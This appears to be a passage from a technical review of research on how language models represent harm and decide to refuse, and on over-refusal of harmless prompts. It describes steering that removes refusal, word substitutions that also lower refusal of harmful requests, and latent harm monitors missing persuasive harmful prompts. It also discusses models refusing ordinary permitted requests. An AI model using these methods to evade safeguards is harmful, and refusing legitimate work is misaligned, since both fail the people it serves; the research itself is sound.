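Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, made these comparisons by steering an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model. Steering had a much smaller effect when they kept the original reasoning than when they let the model write new reasoning. Part of the effect remained when they stopped steering but kept the new reasoning. In this model, refusal therefore depended on both the activations and the written reasoning. The experiment did not show which statements in the reasoning mattered, or whether they accurately described how the model reached its answer.

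Patching at one position can also lose its effect when a model reasons before answering. Weng and colleagues applied the attention patch from harmful prompts to benign ones just before the visible answer began. With reasoning switched on, refusals rose only from 7 to 9 out of 100 in Qwen3-8B and from 8 to 9 in Gemma 4 12B, compared with increases of 28 and 44 without reasoning. This may be because the answer can draw on the whole written analysis, which the patch leaves unchanged. But reasoning can't be the only reason such patches fail, because the same patch didn't change the number of refusals in Qwen3.5-9B even with reasoning off.

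The timing of the measurement also matters. In six Qwen models, Weng and colleagues could read harm from the activations throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs did not add strong support for refusal until just before the answer. A patch in the middle of the reasoning could therefore change the harm information before the model starts using it to refuse.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a small experiment in which GPT-OSS was given reasoning that argued against answering a benign request, and it refused in all seven cases. Reasoning that argued for answering reversed some refusals of harmful requests. Reasoning that argues for refusal is likely to contain words such as "illegal" or "dangerous", so the model could be responding to those words or to the conclusion. Telling these apart would require reasoning that repeats the alarming words but concludes that the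 request is harmless, and reasoning that explains the harm without using them.

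## Measuring how far each word moves the model toward refusal

Patching between a harmful prompt and a harmless one usually changes the words along with the harm. Zhang and colleagues instead added single words to unrelated prompts and measured how far each word moved the model's activations toward refusal. They developed every procedure on Qwen3.5-4B, then repeated the main tests on seven other open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families.

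### Adding one unrelated word

The simplest experiment used 321 harmful prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused at most 80% of the time, which left room for refusals to rise. The researchers inserted one of 99 alarming words, unrelated to the request, at the start, middle or end of each prompt and sampled ten replies to each version. The refusal rate rose by 32 percentage points with the word at the start, 18 in the middle and 30 at the end. On 130 prompts given to all eight models, a word at the end raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 points, depending on the model.

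The comparison used fresh replies to the unmodified prompts, so selecting prompts with few refusals can't explain the rise. But any stray word might change a reply, and this experiment didn't test neutral words to rule that out.

Refusal rose by about as much as before even on prompts where the model could identify the inserted word. To select these prompts, the researchers asked the model in a separate chat to name the word that someone had inserted by accident, and kept only the prompts where it named the right word with a probability above 90%. The model may still treat the word as part of the request when it answers without being told to look for a stray word.

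### Crossing prompts with words

The experiment with word pairs such as "bomb" and "garden" supplied the missing neutral words. Crossing its 96 prompts with its 24 pairs gave 2,304 combinations. For prompt $p$ and pair $w$, the difference in the residual stream at each of the last two template tokens is

$$D_{pw} = \mathbf{x}_{pw}^{\text{alarming}} - \mathbf{x}_{pw}^{\text{neutral}}.$$

The prompt's own properties largely cancel. The researchers then split each difference into four parts:

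$$D_{pw} = \mu + A_p + B_w + I_{pw}.$$

The shared part $\mu$ is the average over all combinations of prompt and word pair. $A_p$ is the average for prompt $p$ minus $\mu$, and $B_w$ is the average for word pair $w$ minus $\mu$. $I_{pw}$ is the remainder, the effect specific to word pair $w$ in prompt $p$.

Suppose, using single numbers instead of vectors, that "bomb" shifts the first prompt by 7 and the second by 3, while "illegal" shifts both by 3. The overall average is 4, and the averages for the first prompt and for "bomb" are both 5, or 1 above the overall average. The shift of 7 is therefore $4 + 1 + 1 + 1$, where the last 1 is specific to "bomb" in the first prompt.

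In Qwen3.5-4B, the parts had these shares of the squared length of the differences:

| Part | Next-to-last template token (%) | Last template token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, $\mu$ | 30 | 21 |
| Prompt, $A_p$ | 32 | 33 |
| Word, $B_w$ | 15 | 16 |
| Combination, $I_{pw}$ | 23 | 30 |

At the next-to-last token, the shared part was twice as large as the word part. For 21 of the 24 words, the average shift had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.96 with $\mu$, where 1 means the same direction. The three exceptions were "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade", which also had the weakest effects on refusal. The prompt and combination parts were large, so the same word can shift the activations quite differently depending on what comes before it.

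To test whether the average $\mu$ holds beyond the data used to compute it, Zhang and colleagues divided the prompts and the words into four groups each. They tested each prompt-word pair with a version of $\mu$ computed without that prompt's group or that word's group. The shift had a positive component along this direction in 95% of the held-out pairs. The rank correlation of 0.65 with the rise in refusal also comes from these pairs. It was calculated after removing the average effect of each prompt and each word, so it doesn't just reflect that some words are more alarming than others.

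Each of the other seven models had its own direction. On 136 prompts with an inserted word, none of them used to build the directions, the correlation between shift and rise in refusal ranged from 0.32 to 0.77 across the eight models. In every model, at least 997 of 1,000 random directions did worse.

### Steering along the shared direction

To test whether the direction affects refusal, the researchers subtracted multiples of $\mu$ from the activations of prompts with an alarming word and added them to prompts without one. In Qwen3.5-4B, they changed both members of a pair at once, subtracting $a\mu$ from the alarming version and adding $a\mu$ to the neutral one. The remaining difference is

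$$D_{pw}(a) = (1-2a)\,\mu + (D_{pw}-\mu),$$

so the shared part disappears at $a = 0.5$. At that dose, refusal fell by 8.0 points on the alarming versions and rose by 8.6 on the neutral ones. The change at the last template token did most of the work, although the shared part makes up less of the difference there.

In all eight models, subtracting $1.5\mu$ from prompts ending in an alarming word lowered refusal by 9 to 28 points. Adding $1.5\mu$ to the unmodified prompts raised it by 4 to 39 points. The subtraction undid 92% of the word's effect in two models but only 41% in Llama 3.2 3B. Since $1.5\mu$ is more than the average word added along the direction, words must also affect refusal in ways $\mu$ doesn't capture, at least in Llama.

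Random directions of the same length changed refusal by no more than 2 points, but this is an easy comparison to win. A model may barely respond to a random direction, while any direction it does respond to might disturb its replies. The researchers therefore enlarged one random direction until it disturbed the model's predictions on harmless prompts as much as $\mu$ did. They measured the disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

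$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_0 \parallel p_a) = \sum_t p_0(t)\,\ln\frac{p_0(t)}{p_a(t)},$$

where $p_0(t)$ and $p_a(t)$ are the probabilities of the next token $t$ before and after steering. Matching the divergence took 1.7 to 4.7 times the dose. Even so, the model's own direction removed 6 to 30 points more refusal than the matched one. A stricter control in Qwen3.5-4B, made from $\mu$ itself by altering the signs of its entries, had about a third of the effect of $\mu$, so some of the influence isn't unique to the exact direction.

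Subtracting more of the direction gives an idea of how much over-refusal it can account for. Qwen3.5-4B refused 88.6% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. Subtracting $3\mu$, three times the shift of a typical alarming word, lowered the refusal rate by 21.5 points, to about two thirds, without reducing the model's score on a test of following instructions.

### Scoring 71,583 words

Zhang and colleagues also used the direction to score individual words. They appended each of 71,583 words to 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tends to refuse, and averaged how far the word moved the activations along the direction. The rankings from two halves of the prompts were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.95. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes scored highest, while words for a literary style or a tone of voice scored lowest.

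The ranking also predicted how words affected refusal in practice. The researchers appended 40 words from across the ranking to 64 new prompts. Words from the bottom 1% lowered refusal by 16.5 points, and words from the top 1% raised it by 36.7. The correlation between the 40 words' scores and their effects was 0.92. In the other seven models, each with its own table of scores, the correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.96.

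However, a word's score depends heavily on the prompts used to measure it. When the researchers repeated the scan on 40 ordinary prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused, the new ranking correlated at only 0.32 with the old one. "Bomb" fell from the 97th percentile to the 70th, and "shoot" from the 91st to the 25th. The ten highest-scoring words in the new ranking were all near the top of the old one, so the strongest triggers are more stable than the familiar weapon words.

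The tables also differed between models. Their correlations with Qwen3.5-4B's table ranged from 0.36 to 0.76, and the Qwen3.5 models resembled each other most. Still, 60 words appeared in the top 1% of all eight tables. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) found a similar pattern with a different method, which estimates how much each part of a prompt contributes to a refusal. Qwen and Gemma models often reacted to the same tokens, such as "sneak", and tokens related to theft or insults ranked high across families.

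### Replacing one word with a synonym

In a more natural test than appending a word, Zhang and colleagues replaced a word already in a harmless prompt that the model refused. They deleted each word in turn to find the one whose removal moved the activations furthest away from refusal. A language model then proposed a synonym without harmful associations. This replacement lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points across the eight models, while replacing a word that had little effect on the activations changed refusal by at most 2 points.

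Some of those synonyms changed the request. Two language models judged whether each edited prompt still asked for the same thing. GPT-6 Luna accepted 61% of the replacements and 86% of those in the control, while Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 79% and 97%. Among the edits that both accepted, the replacement lowered refusal by 2 to 16 points. This smaller range is the better estimate of the effect of wording alone in these prompts, though no human annotators checked the edits.

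The researchers also used the table of scores to choose both the word to replace and its synonym. This lowered refusal by 5 to 29 points, but the first judge found that only a third of the edits kept the request the same. Choosing a random synonym from the proposals achieved most of the reduction, and choosing the lowest-scoring one added only 2 to 8 points. The table was therefore much more useful for choosing the word to replace than for choosing its replacement. How far the edit actually moved the activations in that prompt predicted the size of the effect.

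Changes in wording also lowered refusal of harmful requests to some extent, so part of these models' safety depends on vocabulary.

In all these figures, a reply counts as a refusal if it contains a statement of refusal, even if the model then answers. An alarming word might therefore add an apology without changing the rest of the reply. The researchers also counted substantive answers when they steered Qwen3.5-4B. These rose by 7.2 points when steering reduced refusals and fell by 8.2 points when it increased them, so steering changed what the model provided as well as how it began.

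### Whether attention explains the effect

At the appended word's own position, the difference barely predicted refusal, and 70% to 88% of it was specific to the word. The shared part became larger than the word-specific part only at the template tokens, from about layer 12 onward. Later layers therefore convert many different word signals into a common shift toward refusal. The vector for a word read on its own doesn't point along the shared direction.

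This account seems to conflict with an influential earlier one. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, attributed over-refusal to excessive attention to harmful words. They measured what they call information flow. For attention head $h$ in layer $l$, let $A_{h,l}$ be the attention weights and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss on the model's prediction:

$$I_l = \left|\sum_h A_{h,l} \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,l}}\right|.$$

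The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A word gets a high value if the model attends to it and a small change in that attention would change the prediction.

Shi and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B to classify XSTest prompts as safe or unsafe. About as much information flowed from "kill" to the answer in "How can I kill a Python process?" as in "How can I kill a person?" They concluded that the models use the word as a shortcut. A system prompt that stressed safety increased the flow from harmful words in every layer.

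Equal flow is weak evidence for a shortcut, because "kill" is relevant to both questions. A model could draw on the word equally in each and still use the verb's object to reach the right answer. Classifying a sentence is also a different task from responding to it, so the result may not apply to refusals.

A behavioral experiment in the same paper gives more direct evidence that words matter. Shi and colleagues took ordinary questions that no model refused, replaced a word with a variable that had an alarming name, such as "unethical", and defined the variable in the prompt. Llama 2 7B then refused all the questions from one collection, and GPT-4 refused 10%. The paper reports no version with a neutrally named variable, so the strange format may have caused some of these refusals.

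Their remedy for over-refusal doesn't test the attention account, since it leaves attention alone. It runs the model with and without a system prompt that stresses safety, and changes the scores $y$ of the possible next tokens to

$$y_{\text{with}} - \alpha\,(y_{\text{with}} - y_{\text{without}}).$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this gives the ordinary scores without the system prompt. The researchers used $\alpha = 2.5$, which pushes the model further in the same direction. The average refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts was 37.2% with the system prompt and 20.5% without it, and this method reduced it to 4.8%. This shows that a general tendency to refuse can be reduced, whatever its cause.

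#### Attention weights and their consequences

Zhang and colleagues found no extra attention to alarming words in Qwen3.5-4B. Attention from the token that closes the user's turn to the appended word, summed over all 128 heads, was 7.17 for alarming words and 7.36 for neutral ones. No attention measure predicted the change in refusal well. The MLPs contributed 73% of the shift along the shared direction, nearly all of it from layer 18 onward, while direct attention to the word contributed 1%.

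The two results can both be right because they measure different things. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.1 to both "bomb" and "garden", but a small change in that weight affects the prediction ten times as much for "bomb". The two words then get equal attention, but the information flow from "bomb" is ten times as large. Attention determines how much the model takes from a position, but what it takes depends on the vector there. In Qwen3.5-4B, the vectors that the heads read at the word distinguished unseen alarming words from neutral ones with 92% to 98% accuracy.

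Llama 2 uses ordinary attention in every layer, but Qwen3.5-4B uses it in only 8 of 32. The other 24 use Gated DeltaNet, which carries a running summary of the text forward. That summary could bring information about the word to the end of the prompt without appearing in any attention weight, so the 1% figure understates how much depends on moving that information between positions. MLPs cannot read other positions, so the 73% they write must depend on information that attention or DeltaNet delivered.

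Work on other models fits this split between attention and MLPs. In the 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models that Weng and colleagues compared, probes detected harm more easily in attention outputs than in MLP outputs, especially in early layers. In all 18 tuned models, MLPs contributed more than attention to the extra support for refusal that harmful prompts receive. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that in the late layers of a multilingual model, MLPs raise the score of refusal tokens while attention in the same layer lowers it by almost as much.

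There are exceptions. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B and a Mistral model, one early attention component contributed more to the refusal direction than many components closer to the layer where the researchers measured it. In *EVOREFUSE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied Shi and colleagues' measure to Llama 3.1 8B. In a harmless request for a "dangerous" cake that could "explode" with flavor, the flow from those two words was unusually high and concentrated in the first 15 layers. This is consistent with the model processing the words early, but it doesn't show where that processing leads to a refusal.

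Reducing a model's attention to suspected trigger words should help show whether refusal depends on them. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) reduced four Llama models' attention to words that seemed to trigger refusals, and compliance with safe prompts rose by 2.8 to 9.6 points. But they also adjusted the models' output scores directly, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reducing attention. Rephrasing the prompts worked slightly better in all four models.

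#### How training could create the sensitivity

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether safety training produces the shared direction. Weng and colleagues found that post-training strengthened the MLPs' support for refusal in all 18 pairs, but harm did not become systematically easier to read. The median share of that support coming from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%. These results suggest that post-training mainly attaches refusal to information the base model already has, which could include information about words.

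The form of the training responses affects which information a model uses. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 71% of XSTest's safe prompts after training on explanations of why requests were harmful, but only 39% when a stock refusal came before each explanation. Even the fixed opening "Thank you for asking!" lowered compliance to 44%. The paper also examined which words most affected the model's certainty about its first token. They were risky words in 48 of 79 prompts after training with stock refusals, but in none after training on explanations alone. A uniform opening seems to encourage a model to rely on vocabulary, perhaps because a few words in the prompt are enough to predict that opening.

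### A word alarm or an updated estimate of harm

The shared direction could respond directly to vocabulary, or it could represent the model's estimate of harm, which rises because the word is evidence about the request. Steering cannot distinguish these possibilities, just as it could not for the refusal direction. Comparing with neutral words cannot distinguish them either, because replacing "garden" with "bomb" changes the vocabulary and may also change the model's estimate of what the user wants.

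The replies favor the updated estimate. Zhang and colleagues appended the ten highest-scoring words from the scan on ordinary prompts to 20 new harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. Refusal rose by 37.2 points more than with neutral words. In 98.6% of the refusals, the reply treated the appended word as part of the request. For example, if a request for a travel itinerary ends in a sexual term, the model may take the user to want a sexual trip. The added word changed the request as the model perceived it, and refusing that request may be reasonable.

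Low-scoring words lowered refusal in a similar way. When the researchers appended a word for a style or tone to harmless prompts that the model usually refused, refusal fell by 30 points and the model answered in that style. It had again taken the word as an instruction, and a playful or literary treatment of a subject often poses less risk.

The 98.6% figure does not settle what causes the refusals, because it covers only refusals, and a model that refused because of the word alone would probably also mention the word when explaining itself. Steering has made a model warn about the dangers of yoga, so the explanation in a refusal need not reveal its cause. A useful comparison would be how often the model also treats the word as part of the request when it answers. The ten words were mostly sexual terms and slurs, so the result may not hold for words such as "bomb" or "hack".

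Dependence on context is further evidence against a simple word alarm. An alarm that ignored context would give "shoot" a similar rank in both scans. It would also give similar readings for XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts that share a word like "kill", but the shared direction separated the safe prompts from their unsafe counterparts with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.998. A more elaborate response to vocabulary could produce some of this separation, because the unsafe prompts contain other alarming combinations, such as "kill" with "person". Weng and colleagues found that the safe XSTest prompts a model refused scored higher on harm probes than those it answered, though lower than typical harmful prompts. This pattern fits an overestimate of harm, but such probes may also respond to words.

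The evidence that refusal rests on trigger words comes from results where the request stays the same. Replacing words with synonyms still had an effect of 2 to 16 points among edits that both judges accepted as preserving the request. In the scan on ordinary prompts, a word's score could also be predicted fairly well from the vector the model assigns to the word before processing any context, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Words suggesting an educational, professional or fictional purpose did not lower refusal, although the researchers had expected them to be reassuring. A model updating its estimate of harm might have responded to these words, but a cautious one could reasonably ignore a single unexplained word about purpose.

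Even the synonym results don't show that any word is a trigger in the strict sense, meaning that it raises refusal while the model's estimate of harm, $h$, stays the same. A blunt word can suggest a worse intention than a mild synonym, so $h$ may change even when the literal request does not. A change in $h$ seems to explain the large effects of appended words better than trigger words do, but the smaller effects of synonyms fit either explanation.

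Researchers could add a note to the prompt saying that the alarming word is a typing error. The note should reduce the word's effect on refusal if that effect comes from an estimate of harm, but not if it comes from the word itself. They could also measure the model's representation of harm at the last token of the user's instruction and check whether it rises with refusal. For that test, the alarming word should come at the start of the prompt, because at the end it would be the last token, whose vector mostly carries the word's identity.

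## Separating the judgment of harm from the decision to refuse

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, proposed that a chat model represents the harmfulness of a request at one token position and the decision to refuse it at another. If so, researchers can measure the model's estimate of harm while it processes the original prompt and check whether wording still affects refusal when that estimate stays the same.

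Models refused far fewer harmful requests when the researchers left out the template tokens after the user's instruction. These tokens add no information about the request, so some of the processing that leads to refusal must often happen there. The researchers therefore compared the residual stream at the last token of the instruction, such as the question mark in "How do I kill a Python process?", with the residual stream at the last template token.

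### Four groups of prompts

Comparing harmful requests that a model refuses with harmless requests that it answers cannot show whether its activations reflect harm or refusal, because the two groups differ in both. Zhao and colleagues therefore added harmful requests that the model mistakenly answered and harmless requests that it mistakenly refused. None of the requests used jailbreaks.

They averaged the activations of the correctly handled groups and measured which average each mistaken prompt was closer to. With $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{RH}}$ as the average for refused harmful prompts and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{AH}}$ as the average for answered harmless ones, the score of an activation $\mathbf{x}$ is

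$$s(\mathbf{x}) = \cos(\mathbf{x}, \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{RH}}) - \cos(\mathbf{x}, \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{AH}}).$$

A positive score means that the prompt is closer to the refused harmful group. The averages and scores are separate for each layer and token position. The mistaken prompts changed sides between the two positions:

| Prompt group | Last token of the instruction | Last template token |
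|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Closer to refused harmful prompts | Closer to answered harmless prompts |
| Harmless but refused | Closer to answered harmless prompts | Closer to refused harmful prompts |

Models group prompts by actual harm at the end of the instruction, but by whether the model refuses them at the end of the template. Zhao and colleagues also tested the other template tokens and the tokens just before the end of the instruction. The last token of the instruction was the only position where every model grouped both refused harmless prompts and accepted harmful prompts by harm.

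The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation for the result at the template tokens. The activations there might still reflect the model's judgment of harm, but a mistaken one. The model would then have a roughly correct estimate at the end of the instruction and a worse one a few tokens later, and it would refuse because of the worse one. Grouping prompts by similarity cannot rule this out, so they turned to steering.

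### The harmfulness direction

The harmfulness direction is the average activation at the instruction's last token on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. The refusal direction comes from the template tokens. Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2. Adding either direction made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse harmless requests.

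A low cosine is weaker evidence of two separate concepts when the directions come from different token positions, as they do here. Suppose a model stores its estimate of harm along $\mathbf{u}$ at the end of the instruction, and attention then copies the estimate to the template tokens along a perpendicular direction $\mathbf{v}$. Subtracting averages would give $\mathbf{u}$ at one position and $\mathbf{v}$ at the other, and their cosine would be zero even though both carry the same estimate.

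In GPT-OSS, the measured similarity between the harm and refusal directions can vary greatly with token position. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a cosine of 0.16 between the harm direction at the instruction and the refusal direction further downstream. When both directions came from the instruction token, the cosine was 0.977, which the paper attributes to building them from overlapping sets of prompts. The cosine was 0.49 during the model's written reasoning, where the sets overlapped less. The case for two concepts therefore depends mainly on the mistaken prompts and the effects of steering.

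### The reply inversion task

Both directions can make a model refuse, so refusal rates cannot distinguish between them. Zhao and colleagues designed the reply inversion task to make the two directions' effects differ. They put the user's request into a question, such as "User wants to make a cake. Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model must answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise, so a harmful request calls for an agreeable word and a harmless one for a word typical of refusals.

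The researchers then steered the model as it answered:

| Request | Without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" when added | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" when subtracted | "No" |

Steering a model along the harmfulness direction makes it refuse an ordinary request, but makes it answer "Certainly" when asked whether the request is harmful. A direction that only made refusal words more likely could not do both. This is good evidence that the direction changes something the model uses to judge the request, and that this judgment affects whether it refuses.

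The refusal direction produced "No" in both rows. Zhao and colleagues concluded that it makes a model produce words of refusal without changing its judgment of harm. The bomb example supports the first part of that conclusion, since a direction that raised the estimate of harm should have strengthened "Certainly". The cake example is less informative because the model would have answered "No" anyway. If the refusal direction raised both the estimate of harm and the probability of "No", the two effects could cancel and leave the answer unchanged. Using neutral labels such as "A" and "B", and swapping their meanings halfway through, would remove most of this ambiguity.

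In a forum discussion of the work, Zhao and colleagues confirmed that the "refusal rate" they plotted for this task is the rate of "No" answers. They also expected that if the prompt didn't ask for one of two words, the model would sometimes decline to answer and sometimes say something like "No". The refusal direction may therefore control certain opening words more directly than it controls a general decision to decline.

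A later replication, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found modest effects. Adding a harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's replies and 23% of Llama 3.1 8B's. But in a stricter test that matched the size of the steering vector and included a random direction for comparison, the harm direction reversed none of Llama's replies and pushed them toward "safe". The paper's causal evidence therefore comes from one model.

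The same paper also reports the effect of removing the refusal direction instead of adding it. In OLMo, this lowered the refusal rate from 25% to zero, while accuracy on moral judgments fell only from 75% to 73%. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%. Moral judgment is not the same as estimating harm, but the contrast suggests that refusal is more separate from the judgments behind it in some models than in others.

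### Harm or the words that accompany it

Reply inversion separates harm from refusal, but it doesn't separate harm from wording, because the "bomb" and "cake" requests differ in both. A model could answer the question about harm by checking for alarming words, and adding a direction that represents such words would then also change its answer from "No" to "Certainly". The harmfulness direction is also a difference between averages, so like the refusal direction, it can mix harm with words, topic and form.

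More closely matched prompts reduce this problem but don't always remove it. For example, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* derives its harm direction from matched pairs that can still differ in an alarming word, such as "embezzle".

In Zhao and colleagues' work, the best evidence that the harmfulness direction tracks more than trigger words comes from the harmless prompts that a model wrongly refused. Such prompts often contain trigger words. If the activations at the end of the instruction reflected only whether a trigger word was present, these prompts should have been closer to the harmful group, but they were closer to the harmless one. The harmful prompts that a model answered are further evidence if, as seems likely, the model answered many of them because their wording was mild.

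If the model's estimate of harm, $h$, was low and it refused anyway, something other than that estimate caused the refusal, which could be a trigger word in the strict sense. So the evidence that the model represents harm, and not just words, is also evidence that some over-refusals bypass that representation. Alternatively, the model may raise its estimate at the template tokens, in which case $h$ at the end of the instruction is not the final value.

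#### How strong the evidence is

The clustering result shows which group a prompt is closer to, but a word could move a harmless prompt much of the way toward the harmful group without changing that result. Suppose harmful prompts have an average score of 0.4, ordinary harmless ones average −0.4, and a refused question about killing a Python process scores −0.1. The question still counts as harmless, but it has moved 0.3 of the 0.8 that separates the groups. That shift might cause a refusal if the model's refusal threshold is low. Weng and colleagues' harm probes showed this kind of shift in XSTest's over-refused prompts.

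The clustering result still needs a lexical control, which a word-counting classifier could provide. The classifier would learn from the same refused harmful prompts and answered harmless prompts, then classify the prompts that the model wrongly refused or answered. It might also group "How do I kill a Python process?" with the harmless prompts, because "Python" and "process" are common in harmless requests and could outweigh "kill". In that case, the clustering would rule out a simple response to trigger words, but not a broader response to vocabulary. If the classifier grouped the refused harmless prompts with the harmful ones while the model's activations did not, the case for a representation of harm would be much stronger.

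The last token of the instruction causes another problem because, unlike the template tokens, it differs between prompts. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) built a harm direction at that position for many separately trained models. The identity of the last token explained how far prompts extended along the direction in 71 training runs, with only four exceptions. In the prompts used to build the direction, 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones, so the direction could have reflected missing punctuation rather than harm. The researchers stopped using the harm direction as a comparison for the refusal direction.

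The same flaw could reproduce the clustering result. Suppose the refused harmful prompts end in a word and the answered harmless ones end in punctuation. Over-refusal prompts are often questions, so they would end in a question mark and be closer to the harmless group, whether or not the model represented them as harmful. Harmful prompts that the model answered would still end in a word and be closer to the harmful group. This difference in endings would also explain why the tokens just before the end did not show the same pattern.

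The steering results make it unlikely that prompt endings fully explain the clustering in Zhao and colleagues' models. If the direction only detected punctuation, there would be no obvious reason to expect steering along it to change a model's answer to a question about harm. But the direction could combine endings with harm, so the clustering is moderate evidence against the view that refusal rests on trigger words alone, and the test needs to be repeated with prompts that control for endings.

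Every prompt in such a repeat should end in the same token, and the set should include all four combinations of harm and trigger word. If the score at the end of the instruction follows harm whether or not the word is present, the direction represents more than vocabulary. The researcher could then compare harmless prompts with equal scores and check whether the model more often refuses those with a trigger word. If it does, the word has an effect that this estimate of harm does not explain. The researcher could also compare the harmfulness direction with the shared word direction that Zhang and colleagues measured at the template tokens, by checking whether adding each one changes the model's answer about harm.

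### Differences between categories of harm

Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. This is what we would expect if a model estimated many kinds of harm and then made one decision about whether to refuse. But vocabulary also differs between categories (requests about fraud and weapons share few words), so harmfulness directions that mostly represented vocabulary would vary too.

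*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a linear classifier to sort harmful prompts into ten categories using the residual stream at the last prompt token. The best layer reached an average AUROC of 0.937 on new prompts, compared with 0.497 when the labels were shuffled. Block 0, the earliest layer tested, already reached 0.903. The model has done little to combine words at that point, so most of the information about the category probably comes from individual words. The experiment measured only what kind of harm a prompt involved, not how harmful it was.

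Research across languages gives some evidence that harm information does not depend on particular spellings. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, a probe identified a prompt's language with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1 but only 40% at layer 11, where chance was 17%. Harm was detectable in the middle layers, in a form shared across languages. As with the deciphered messages, though, those layers could be representing an alarming concept rather than harm itself, since translation preserves the concept too.

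### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues used the same clustering to build Latent Guard, a classifier that labels a request harmful or harmless from the model's own activations. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate eight-billion-parameter model trained to moderate content. On harmful requests disguised with persuasive language, Latent Guard on Qwen2 was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. They report that Latent Guard also did especially well on harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused. A developer could therefore use it to let a model answer such requests.

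We would expect good accuracy on over-refused prompts from a classifier that represents harm, but this accuracy is not independent of the clustering result. Both results rely on the same measure of similarity to two groups, so any confusion between harm and prompt endings would affect both. The persuasion prompts are all harmful, so accuracy on them means little without a false alarm rate.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared methods at the same false alarm rate. It tested Latent Guard at both token positions on reworded prompts, alongside text-only classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and the model's own tendency to refuse. The latent monitors did no better than the model's own behavior.

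At the last template token, Latent Guard flagged harmful prompts that the model appeared to answer and that the model's probability of starting with a refusal did not flag. There were 45 such prompts for Llama 3 8B, 218 for Gemma 3 12B and 143 for Qwen3 8B. The researchers read the openings of 12 of these replies and judged that most of the gain came from near-refusals, though Latent Guard also caught some full compliance. Llama Guard 3 and both versions of Latent Guard all missed 366 persuasive harmful requests that Llama 3 8B answered, 411 that Gemma 3 12B answered and 568 that Qwen3 8B answered.

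These results are compatible with a separation between judging harm and deciding to refuse, but they limit its practical value. If a model often recognized harm in requests it still answered, monitoring that recognition should catch many harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. When requests are reworded or persuasive, the model may fail to recognize the harm.

Fine-tuning on replies seems to affect refusal more than the harm information. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the activations at the end of those instructions still fell in the harmful group. This supports the claim that harm and refusal are represented separately. But a representation of vocabulary would probably survive the same training, because learning to comply doesn't require a model to stop distinguishing "bomb" from "garden".

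### Later measurements of the separation

Several later studies also found that models represent harm and refusal along different directions. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, the change in activations that accompanied refusal had a cosine of at most 0.10 with the harm direction at every layer. This change grew in size from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, so the model detected harm in the middle layers and produced most of the refusal signal later. But when the harm direction was added at layer 10 in a single pass, its effect on refusal words disappeared before the output. This conflicts with the steering results in Llama and Qwen, and the reason may be how the vector was added or a difference between the models.

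*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) applies the distinction to languages with little training data. It measures how well a harm direction separates harmful from harmless prompts in each language and tests whether adding or removing the direction changes refusal. It concludes that models fail in these languages because they don't act on information about harm, not because they lack it.

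#### HARC

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compared the harm and refusal directions at each layer. They measured both directions on the same 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless conversations from UltraChat, changing only the token position. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions were most similar around layer 12 and separated in the late layers, from about 20 to 28. In Qwen2.5 7B, their cosine similarity stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network but rose sharply at layer 28. Whether harm and refusal look separate therefore depends on both the layer and the model.

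They also looked for both concepts in the model's reply, which avoids the difference in token position. They averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of reply: ordinary answers, refusals, and harmful answers that they obtained by removing the refusal direction. With $\mathbf{b}$, $\mathbf{f}$ and $\mathbf{g}$ as the respective averages, the directions before scaling are

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{harm}} = \mathbf{g} - \mathbf{b}, \qquad \mathbf{v}_{\text{refusal}} = \mathbf{f} - \mathbf{g}.$$

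The refusals and harmful answers respond to the same requests, so the words of the request should largely cancel in the refusal direction. They don't cancel in the harm direction, because the ordinary answers respond to different requests.

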